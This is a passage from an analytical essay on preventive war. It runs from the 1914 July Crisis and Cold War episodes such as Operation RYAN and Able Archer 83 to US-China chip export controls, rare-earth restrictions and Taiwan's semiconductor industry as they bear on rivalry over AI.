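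The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, changed his position similarly within a month. In early June he rejected a preventive strike, saying it would topple several thrones. In early July, after the assassination of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo, he and the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. In his diary, Bethmann's assistant Kurt Riezler quoted the chancellor as saying, "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows". Some scholars suspect that Riezler rewrote these entries later, which makes them weaker evidence. But Bethmann also told a liberal politician in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

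Austria-Hungary's reasoning was similar. Its foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, told his fellow ministers on 7 July that they should get ahead of their enemies by forcing a confrontation now, since they would not be able to later. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* treats this as an argument for preventive war against a strengthening Russia.

It is hard to deny that fear of decline was present, especially at the top of the army. Lambi finds in *Epilogue* that the army saw 1914 as the opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. It is less clear how much such advocacy proves. According to a 1914-1918-online article on German armament, the elder Moltke, uncle of the Moltke who was chief of staff in 1914, asked for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen asked for one in 1905. None of these requests led to war, even in 1905, when Russia was at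 its weakest.

By the end of July 1914 the argument was about days instead of years. On 29 July Moltke sent Bethmann a memorandum, printed in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, that pressed for mobilization because Russia was already preparing, which is preemption in the sense used here. The memorandum also predicted that the coming war would ruin the civilization of most of Europe for decades, yet Moltke still urged his government on. This counts against the assumption that leaders who foresee a catastrophe will avoid it. But Moltke thought Germany could still win, and a general facing nuclear retaliation would find victory much harder to believe in.

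### Fischer, Copeland and Clark

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war and had pursued world power through it. According to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Fischer held that instability at home made the regime's policy aggressive, and that the regime wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917 because it believed time was running out. On this account, Russian growth does more to explain the date of the war than the reason for it, since a contented Germany might have tolerated a stronger Russia. Germany's own growth matters more, because it gave the country the means to pursue its ambitions and produced a large working class that its rulers distrusted.

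Dale Copeland agrees with Fischer that German leaders acted by calculation, but thinks they wanted security. *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars come from militarily dominant states that expect a deep, unavoidable decline. Copeland distinguishes military and economic power from potential power, meaning the population, land and resources a country can draw on for later growth. Germany was ahead of Russia in military strength and industry but hopelessly behind in potential power, so its leaders could expect Russia to catch up whatever they did at home. Copeland holds that they preferred a continental war to a quick local punishment of Serbia because 1914 was a good opportunity to fight, and perhaps the last.

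Copeland's account is the most worrying of the competing explanations for anyone who hopes that great powers will tolerate a rival's broad lead. If Copeland is right, a government that does not want conquest can still start a great war over a forecast, years before its rival has overtaken it. The account also helps explain the puzzle in the output figures, which show that Russia's economy had barely gained on Germany's. Russia's population was already 2.6 times as large as Germany's, and German leaders were extrapolating from that.

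Stephen Schuker, who took part in the same exchange as Copeland, doubts that Germany had a threat to prevent. German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, and he thinks so vague and distant a threat does not make a war preventive. Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange, thinks German fears do not look unreasonable. The bargaining model partly supports Jervis, since the commitment problem requires only that nothing would restrain Russia later, not that Russia already planned to attack. But an uncertain threat should weigh less than a certain one, and in 1914 the generals tended to treat the Russian threat as certain.

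German businessmen saw the trend differently. In June 1914 the Kaiser asked the banker Max Warburg whether Germany would do better to strike before Russia finished its railways. Warburg advised him to wait because Germany grew stronger with every year of peace, a view the output figures support. The British ambassador reported that the financial and industrial classes were "dead against a war in any shape". Jarausch, who quotes this remark, finds no proof that industrialists pressed for war.

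Marc Trachtenberg objects to any account that singles Germany out. He accepts that Germany was waging a preventive war, but argues that Russian and French leaders thought along similar lines. Copeland replies that both governments would have preferred the status quo and mobilized only because they expected war within days. If Copeland is right, fear of decline drove Germany to war, while Russia and France were reacting to the threat of attack.

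In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark spreads responsibility for the war across all the capitals. He emphasizes Serbian nationalism, alliances that drew France and Russia into a Balkan quarrel, and governments in which it was often unclear who controlled foreign policy. In his account, growth is mostly background, and the same shift in power could have passed without war if leaders had handled the crisis better. Exaggerated views of that growth still did some damage. French and British officials also overrated Russia's strength, which made France more confident and Britain more anxious to stay on good terms with Russia. Alliances do not fully explain the war either, since 1914-1918-online reports the view that they generally restrained war before 1914.

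Jarausch thinks Bethmann was running a calculated risk, which fits the sequence of events better than either a planned war or an accident. The chancellor hoped for a short local war that would restore Austria-Hungary's prestige and perhaps split France from Russia. He could accept a continental war, because the generals promised a good chance of winning it, but not one that Britain joined. On 23 July he assured the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to enter at once. The threat of British intervention, which had deterred Germany in 1912, therefore failed in 1914, when the expected decline was nearer and the chancellor took the threat less seriously.

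This is consistent with Fearon's view that the preventive motive was a contributing cause. Stevenson similarly concludes that the arms race and the shift in the military balance were a precondition for the war and critical to its timing, but not enough to explain it. He points out that a comparable race between 1887 and 1893 ended in a fairly stable balance at a higher level of armament, whereas before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, as in 1914, military chiefs thought it better to fight than to wait.

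### Why Britain let the United States pass

Some British leaders did regret missing an earlier chance for preventive war. In 1902 Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, wrote that Britain could have reduced the power of the United States to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War forty years earlier, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation".

Britain and the United States came closest to fighting in the winter of 1895–96, over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. President Grover Cleveland demanded arbitration and told Congress that the United States would enforce whatever line its own commission drew. Britain agreed to arbitrate, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. Britain then made further concessions. In a 1901 treaty, it gave up its right to a share in any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge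 on a tribunal over the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. The Royal Navy also reduced its forces in the western Atlantic.

Britain could bear these concessions because the United States was far away. The United States could have seized Canada, which Britain could hardly defend, but it could not invade Britain and had not tried to build an army that might. Its output was more than twice Germany's, but it had less than a fifth as many soldiers and sailors. The shift was also slow, which favours peace in the bargaining model. From 1870 to 1913 the American economy grew at about 3.9 per cent a year and the British at 1.9 per cent, so the American economy took about 35 years to double in size relative to Britain's.

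Britain also had a rival nearer home in Germany. In January 1896, a few weeks after Cleveland's message to Congress, the Kaiser publicly congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British-led raid, and British anger turned towards Germany. Two years later Germany began to build a large battle fleet across the North Sea, and any ships Britain kept in American waters were then unavailable to face it.

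In *Safe Passage* (2017), a history running from the 1820s to the 1920s, Kori Schake argues that Britain and the United States came to see themselves as alike, and that strategic convenience alone does not explain their peaceful relations. Britain became more democratic as the United States acquired an empire, until each thought it had more in common with the other than with any other country. The political scientist Christopher Layne disagrees about the Venezuelan crisis, arguing that Britain backed down because its forces were overstretched, not out of fellow feeling for a democracy.

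Layne's explanation seems to account better for the decision not to fight in 1895–96. Schake's more fully explains why Britain kept conceding without assuming that each demand would lead to endless others. A declining state has less need for a binding promise from a rising state if it thinks it understands what that state wants. However, Schake does not present the case as one that others can easily copy, and she observes that the United States, once dominant, imposed its own rules on Britain too.

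The disputes were also easier to settle. Canal rights and stretches of border can change hands, much as provinces did under the old practice of compensation. Russia could hardly have handed over part of its population, and it would not have given up railways it thought it needed for defence. Nobody tried very hard to find a substitute. Trachtenberg, in *New Light on 1914?*, finds it "astonishing" how little attention governments gave in July 1914 to the possible terms of a settlement.

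### Allison's sixteen cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard listed sixteen cases since about 1500, including both of these, in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and judged that twelve had ended in war. Allison named the pattern the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s.

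Allison codes the First World War as a rising Germany challenging a ruling Britain. But in the German documents, the motive for preventive war is Germany's expectation that it would fall behind Russia, and Britain did not start the war out of fear of German growth. Joseph Nye made this objection in 2017 and added that it is unclear what counts as a case. For example, Britain was the leading power of the mid-nineteenth century, yet it stood by while Prussia built the German Empire through three wars.

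The list includes some odd pairs. Allison counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although the American economy was more than four times the size of Japan's and Japan was not about to overtake it. Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), criticizes both the choice of cases and the loose use of "rising" and "ruling". Allison says he tried to include every case, not a sample, but that defence works only if the rule for inclusion is clear. Historians remember challenges that ended in war more readily than those that came to nothing. Removing Japan and adding four forgotten peaceful transitions would lower the share of wars from 75 to 58 per cent.

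Even a perfect count would not tell us much about how far growth contributed to each war, as the argument over 1914 shows. It would also combine periods in which the likely damage from war differed greatly. All twelve of Allison's wars began before any state could answer a rival's attack with nuclear weapons, and both of his cases from after 1945 stayed peaceful. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and in one of them, the Cold War, the challenger never overtook the leader.

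## Soviet fears of American precision weapons, 1977–1987

The closest precedent for one nuclear power having a broad lead over another is from the last years of the Cold War, when the United States tried to offset the size of the Soviet army with electronics. In the mid-1970s, many Western analysts thought the Soviet Union might win a conventional war in Europe. Soviet generals then came to believe that American guided weapons would eliminate their chance of winning such a war, and that Soviet industry could not produce anything to counter them.

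### Striking deep behind the front

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks than NATO and planned to send them forward in waves, or echelons. The first would wear NATO down and the second would break through. NATO usually answered by threatening to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but using them would have devastated West Germany, which it was trying to defend. In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, guided missiles destroyed tanks and aircraft at a startling rate, which suggested an alternative. According to War on the Rocks, the American "offset strategy" aimed to make up for the Pact's numbers with better technology and to reduce NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons.

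William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, told Congress in testimony quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine that American forces should be able to hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began a programme called Assault Breaker to combine the technologies needed to do this. An aircraft behind NATO's lines would use radar to find columns of vehicles deep in Pact territory. Computers on the ground would turn the radar tracks into target coordinates, a job that armed forces now give partly to AI. A missile would then fly to the area and release small guided munitions, each with its own sensor for finding a tank. According to Small Wars Journal, these weapons promised to be as accurate at maximum range as against targets in plain sight, so NATO could attack the second echelon while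 it was still on the road.

In 1982 the US Army adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine built around deep attack, and in 1984 NATO adopted a related plan, Follow-on Forces Attack. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, by Dmitry Adamsky, reports that General Donn Starry, the "father" of AirLand Battle, thought deep strikes would delay the Soviet second echelon long enough to get political permission to use battlefield nuclear weapons.

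Little of this equipment existed when Soviet officers began to worry about it. Assault Breaker was a four-year demonstration, and the radar aircraft and missiles that grew out of it were first used in combat in 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the gains from the whole strategy took most of twenty years to arrive. Stealth aircraft came sooner. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Transformation and Transition*, describe how Perry skipped the normal development stages to get the first ones in four years, although the Air Force had seen limited value in them. But there were only a few dozen of these secret aircraft, and they could not replace the rest of the system.

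### Ogarkov's forecast

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, gave the best-known Soviet assessment. In the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* on 9 May 1984, he argued that new guided weapons and automated control systems could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, and so nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. Soviet theorists called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex, a network of sensors, command computers and long-range weapons that lets an army strike a target soon after finding it. By the mid-1980s, according to War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*, the theorists had concluded that the American version would match the destructive effects of tactical nuclear weapons. The comparison applied only to battlefields, where a conventional missile might stop a tank division as surely as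 a small nuclear warhead, and not to the destruction a large warhead could cause in a city.

Since about 1977 the Soviet General Staff had been preparing for a conventional war that would defeat NATO before either side used nuclear weapons. Its plan depended on the second echelon reaching the front, much as Germany's plan in 1914 depended on Russia's trains being slow. In both cases a rival's new technology threatened to ruin the plan without any great change in the two economies. Failure would have left Germany open to a Russian march on Berlin, whereas NATO still could not have safely invaded the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union stood to lose a means of attack and some influence over Western Europe, a serious loss but not one that threatened its survival.

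Earlier American leads had been short. Ogarkov liked to recall, in a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, a hydrogen bomb one year after and nuclear-powered missile submarines seven years after. Each was a large state project with a single goal, which a planned economy could do well. Guided weapons needed cheap, reliable microchips and a lot of software, and in the West much of the progress in both came from firms competing for civilian customers. The Soviet Union had no such market, and Western export controls limited what it could buy. It also had little room to spend more, since Western estimates put its military spending at around 15 per cent of output, more than twice the American share. The journalist Leslie Gelb later reported that Ogarkov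 had told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and had wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

Meanwhile, Soviet factories produced more of the weapons they already knew how to make. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, estimates that Moscow bought 5 to 10 per cent more military equipment in 1983, apparently by making fewer civilian goods. Moscow switched some plants from tractors to tanks, which the Americans were learning to destroy from a distance.

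Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB until 1982 and then Soviet leader until his death in February 1984, had a more political worry. In July 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. He said they wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found the remark in East German files. Andropov's worry closely matches Fearon's account, in which a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

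### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Andropov also made it the KGB's first priority to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. Its list of indicators eventually grew to 292. Officers abroad were supposed to watch for signs such as blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington. The CIA (1997) attributes some of this anxiety to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. Moscow also rewarded alarming reports. KGB officers in London who did not believe an attack was coming still sent whatever fitted the list, and Moscow praised them for a report on a local campaign for blood donors.

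The programme's computer model is more directly relevant to a broad lead because it measured economic and political power as well as military power. According to the Advisory Board, it combined 40,000 weighted elements into a single score for a country, with the United States fixed at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board says the model was meant to detect when Soviet strength had declined so far that a preemptive attack might be justified, but it found no evidence that the model was tied to any war plan.

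The KGB measured how far the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union overall, and treated a large enough gap as a warning of nuclear attack, because its analysts assumed that the United States might strike once it was decisively stronger. If other governments reason this way, a broad lead could cause a nuclear crisis even if it did not weaken anyone's nuclear forces.

Miles doubts that Soviet leaders relied on RYAN. The East German files describe it as a research problem, and a month before Able Archer the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the KGB had not yet made the fundamental decisions about it. Wolf considered RYAN a waste of time. Miles and the Board also disagree about dates, since the Board thinks the model was running by 1979 but Miles traces the joint Warsaw Pact effort to 1982. As long as the KGB's archives stay closed, nobody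 outside Russia can establish how seriously the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, took the model's scores.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It held a similar exercise every year, but this one came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and shortly before new American nuclear missiles were due to arrive in Western Europe. The Advisory Board reports that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and nearly all flying except reconnaissance stopped for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

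Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The Board judged that he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had warned them that Soviet thinking might have changed. In a 1989 memorandum quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had begun to prepare as a precaution.

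The Board concluded that the United States may have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticized American intelligence for stating confidently in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, despite knowing so little about how those leaders made decisions. But it admitted that it was hard to gauge how deeply the exercise had concerned them.

Miles is one of several historians who think there was no serious war scare. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, he finds no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack under cover of Able Archer or considered one of their own. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the airliner, but its first two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. An East German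 spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the simulated use of nuclear weapons. It would have been unlikely to end the alert then if it had feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

Some of the alarm was also deliberate propaganda. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise describes a Soviet campaign claiming that war might follow if the new missiles were installed. However, the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that the State Department has since removed 15 pages from its official history, including records showing that Soviet military leaders did fear they were vulnerable to a preemptive nuclear strike.

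Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo. The deleted records do not refute him, since a general can believe his missiles would not survive a surprise attack without expecting one. But the local alerts did happen, and an American counter-alert could have made the situation worse whatever the Politburo believed.

### Which weapons Moscow feared

Nearly all of this alarm was about nuclear weapons. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. The Soviets calculated that it would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, compared with about thirty for missiles launched from the United States. They overestimated the missile, whose range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres and a warhead that could penetrate the ground to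 reach command posts. The threat to command posts mattered because probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorize retaliation, and Andropov, one of them, was dying.

Miles describes a second, longer-term nuclear fear that accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, might destroy most of the Soviet arsenal, and that President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence might stop whatever was left. In the terms of the 2025 proposal, this would have given the United States a strategic monopoly, whereas Ogarkov's reconnaissance-strike complexes threatened subnuclear dominance at most.

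The Soviet Union responded differently to the nuclear and conventional threats. Against the nuclear threat, it cut the time its submarines needed to launch missiles from four hours to twenty minutes or less by about 1985, and its armed forces practised surviving a surprise strike. It met the conventional threat mostly with military writings, requests for money, and espionage. According to the Advisory Board, KGB officers had the impression by mid-1984 that headquarters was now most worried about an American technological breakthrough. By the end of the year, collecting scientific intelligence had the same priority as RYAN. Stealing technology is hostile, but it is far less dangerous than shortening nuclear launch times.

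Conventional and nuclear threats were not fully separate, since precise conventional weapons could in principle also hit missile silos and command posts. One intelligence report known to the Board claimed that many Soviet officials under Andropov had discussed a desperate first strike to "level the playing field". This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a motive for preventive war, but it is a single report from an undisclosed source.

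### Why the Soviet Union gave way

In November 1984 Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to resume arms talks. Gorbachev took over the following March, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20 and the Pershing II, the weapon that had most alarmed Moscow. The treaty did little to reduce the American lead in radars, aircraft and short-range guided missiles, which Gorbachev hoped to narrow by reforming the economy.

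Nuclear deterrence is the best explanation for the absence of war. Even Ogarkov, one of the gloomiest senior officials, wrote in September 1983 that only suicides would gamble on a nuclear first strike, because the defender would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. The same reasoning made falling behind in conventional arms tolerable. In the bargaining model, a war that would bring nuclear retaliation is a bad choice even for a state that expects a steep decline. But deterrence cannot explain why Moscow turned from competition to concessions, since it had been in place throughout the arms race.

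Economic weakness better explains the Soviet concessions, though weakness does not always lead to peace. In 1914, German generals wanted to fight soon partly because Germany would struggle to pay for further arms buildups. The Soviet Union had a similar problem but could not hope to win a war, so it could only accept inferiority or negotiate.

Leadership seems to have mattered mainly for the timing and extent of the change. The thaw began before Gorbachev took power. RYAN had lost its urgency by mid-1984, the Politburo dismissed Ogarkov that September, and Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov, who shared Ogarkov's suspicions, died in December. A more orthodox leader than Gorbachev might have kept military spending high for another decade, but he would have had little more reason to attack.

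The Soviet precedent is reassuring about a lead that develops over twenty years and mainly affects one kind of warfare, but it is less informative about AI that transforms a rival's whole economy in five years. The Soviet Union also ceased to exist within four years of the treaty, so a government choosing between accommodation and sabotage today might see its example as a reason not to accommodate.

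### China after the Gulf War

In the Gulf War in early 1991, an American-led coalition used many of these weapons to destroy much of the Iraqi army in six weeks, with very few losses of its own. Iraq's tanks were largely Soviet and Chinese designs, so the Chinese army could roughly judge how it would have fared in Iraq's place. In January 1993 China's leaders adopted a new military strategy of preparing to win local wars under "high-technology conditions". The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, in *Active Defense* (2019), identifies the Gulf War as the main external reason for the change.

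The modernization that followed took more than two decades. China bought fighters, submarines and destroyers from Russia, built a large force of conventional missiles, and increased its official defence budget by more than 10 per cent almost every year until 2015. China did not go to war to stop the American lead from growing, even after two humiliations. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in response to Chinese missile tests, and in 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

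China's patience is weaker evidence than the Soviet case because China's economy was growing at about 10 per cent a year, which made waiting the obvious policy. China could also buy civilian electronics from almost anyone and advanced weapons from Russia, which was desperate for money. A country that fell behind in AI and saw no way to catch up would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's in 1984.

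The build-up was peaceful, but it has made the western Pacific more dangerous for the United States. China has developed missiles that can strike American air bases and carriers there, partly because of what precision weapons had done to Iraq.

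## Chip controls, rare earths and Taiwan

China had easy access to foreign electronics after the Gulf War, but it no longer has such access to the hardware for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China has responded by restricting exports of metals that American industry needs. Neither country has an overwhelming advantage yet, but each is trying to stop the other from gaining one.

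### Chips against metals, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the chips that train large AI models and the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then sold China versions that the rule allowed because the links between chips were slower. The department closed this loophole in October 2023. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses.

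The 2023 rule rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the rule's limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the limit, scores about 2,400.

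In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, wrote that some of the new rules were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries of concern. China already required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The day after the new US rules, it banned their sale to the United States.

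China's strongest countermeasure was to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include high-performance magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Gains Strategic Edge as Trump Softens Tariff Pressure Ahead of Summit*. In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Ford soon had to close a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran out of magnets. Tariffs on both sides had passed 100 per cent, but in May the two governments agreed to cut them to 30 per cent on Chinese goods and 10 per cent on American ones.

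The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. On 9 October China imposed export controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff the next day (Deccan Herald, *Fentanyl, rare earths, tariffs*). Each government could blame the other for starting the crisis. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American ownership rule until 9 November 2026. China suspended its October controls but kept its April licensing requirements, which cover metals used in missiles as well as electric cars (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires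 January 10*, 2026).

In January 2026 Washington loosened the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials approve sales to China of chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000. This includes Nvidia's H200 but not its newer B200, which scores about 36,000. Shipments of each permitted chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

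Smaller exchanges continued through the summer, many of them listed in China Briefing's running timeline, *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025). In April the Commerce Department reportedly ordered toolmakers to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, a Shanghai chipmaker. In June the Pentagon designated 188 more Chinese entities as military companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. China responded by barring exports of goods with military uses to ten American firms, several of which make drones or robots. In July the United States banned new models of foreign-made advanced robots, and in August China stopped exporting drones and drone parts to the United States. The dispute had spread from chips to robots and drones, which would turn AI into factory output and military strength.

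On 9 November 2026 China extended the truce to 10 January 2027. A week later, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that companies now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. The new rule also formally cancelled President Joe Biden's worldwide licensing system of January 2025, which officials had declined to enforce since May 2025. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

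China threatened to retaliate, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the chip dispute unresolved and that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

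This record is fairly reassuring. For four years, both governments have relied on licences, blacklists and tariffs, which, unlike the bombing of a factory, can be reversed by publishing a notice. Each has suspended some of its measures when the other's began to hurt. But this restraint comes from mutual dependence, which both are trying to end. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the main American rare-earth mining company and guaranteed it a minimum price. Chinese technology companies still need some American chips, as Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* notes, but Beijing is working to replace them. If both succeed, each will be able to hurt the other's industry with less fear of retaliation.

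### Protecting a lead or containing a rival

American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". When Biden announced his worldwide licensing system, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the goal as having the world's AI run "on American rails". The Trump administration's January 2026 rule loosened the controls but still cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Its conditions are supposed to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

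Chinese leaders say the same policy is meant to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". After the November 2026 rule, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", in a statement that appears in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The mention of "development interests" is significant because China's 2011 white paper on foreign policy includes the conditions for continued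 economic development among the country's core interests, alongside sovereignty and territorial integrity.

The two descriptions are closer than either government admits. A country can preserve its lead only by speeding itself up or slowing its rival down, and export controls do the second. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how much output will depend on computing power, limiting a rival's chips also limits its future workforce, which makes Beijing's description easier to defend. China also presents its own restrictions as protective. It justified its June blacklist partly by citing its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons, and called its August measures "restrained".

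Still, "all-round containment" is an exaggeration. The November rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and most trade in ordinary goods continues. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* observes that Trump's officials offer looser chip controls to win trade concessions. A government that considered the controls essential to its survival would probably not do this. Bargaining over them makes American policy look less hostile, but it also makes American promises less reliable, because Washington might withdraw its concessions in a later dispute.

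The November rule also blurs the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary commercial AI, on which the 2025 proposal depends. The rule's title refers to remote access to "American super intelligence technology", but it covers chips that also run ordinary commercial AI. If Washington uses the same name for both, Beijing cannot easily tell whether it faces industrial competition or an attempt to build superintelligence first.

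### Taiwan's factories

Most of the chips in this dispute come from Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Its first Arizona plant started volume production in late 2024 and in October 2025 produced its first wafer for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. But TSMC began making its newest chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and plans to start making them in Arizona only towards the end of the decade. Most advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, also takes place in Taiwan.

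China's own output is much smaller. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the Dutch lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips a year when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI more than China's. That is plausible, partly because American controls already deny China legal access to the best of Taiwan's output, so it would have less to lose. The effect would take time, however, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the United States started with ten times China's computing power, received no new chips and retired a fifth of its stock each year, while China's stock grew by 30 per cent a year, China would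 need almost five years to catch up. Chinese companies would also lose new supplies of the Taiwanese-made chips that they now rent abroad or buy under licence.

AI is also only part of what China would risk in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cut China's output by about 17 per cent in the first year and America's by about 7 per cent. A Chinese leader might see an advantage for China in the AI race, but not for its economy as a whole.

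People in Taiwan often call the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that China will not attack factories it depends on and that the rest of the world will not let it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. That dependence greatly weakens the idea that China would invade to get the chips.

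The same dependence makes Taiwan a tempting target for coercion. Taiwan imports more than 90 per cent of its energy and stores only enough natural gas for about 11 days. By stopping gas tankers, China could slow chip production without damaging any factories, then offer to let the ships through in exchange for political concessions or an end to the chip controls. The West would feel the chip shortage quickly, but it would have to decide whether to risk war over what China might call a customs inspection. The shield therefore protects Taiwan better against an invasion than against a partial blockade.

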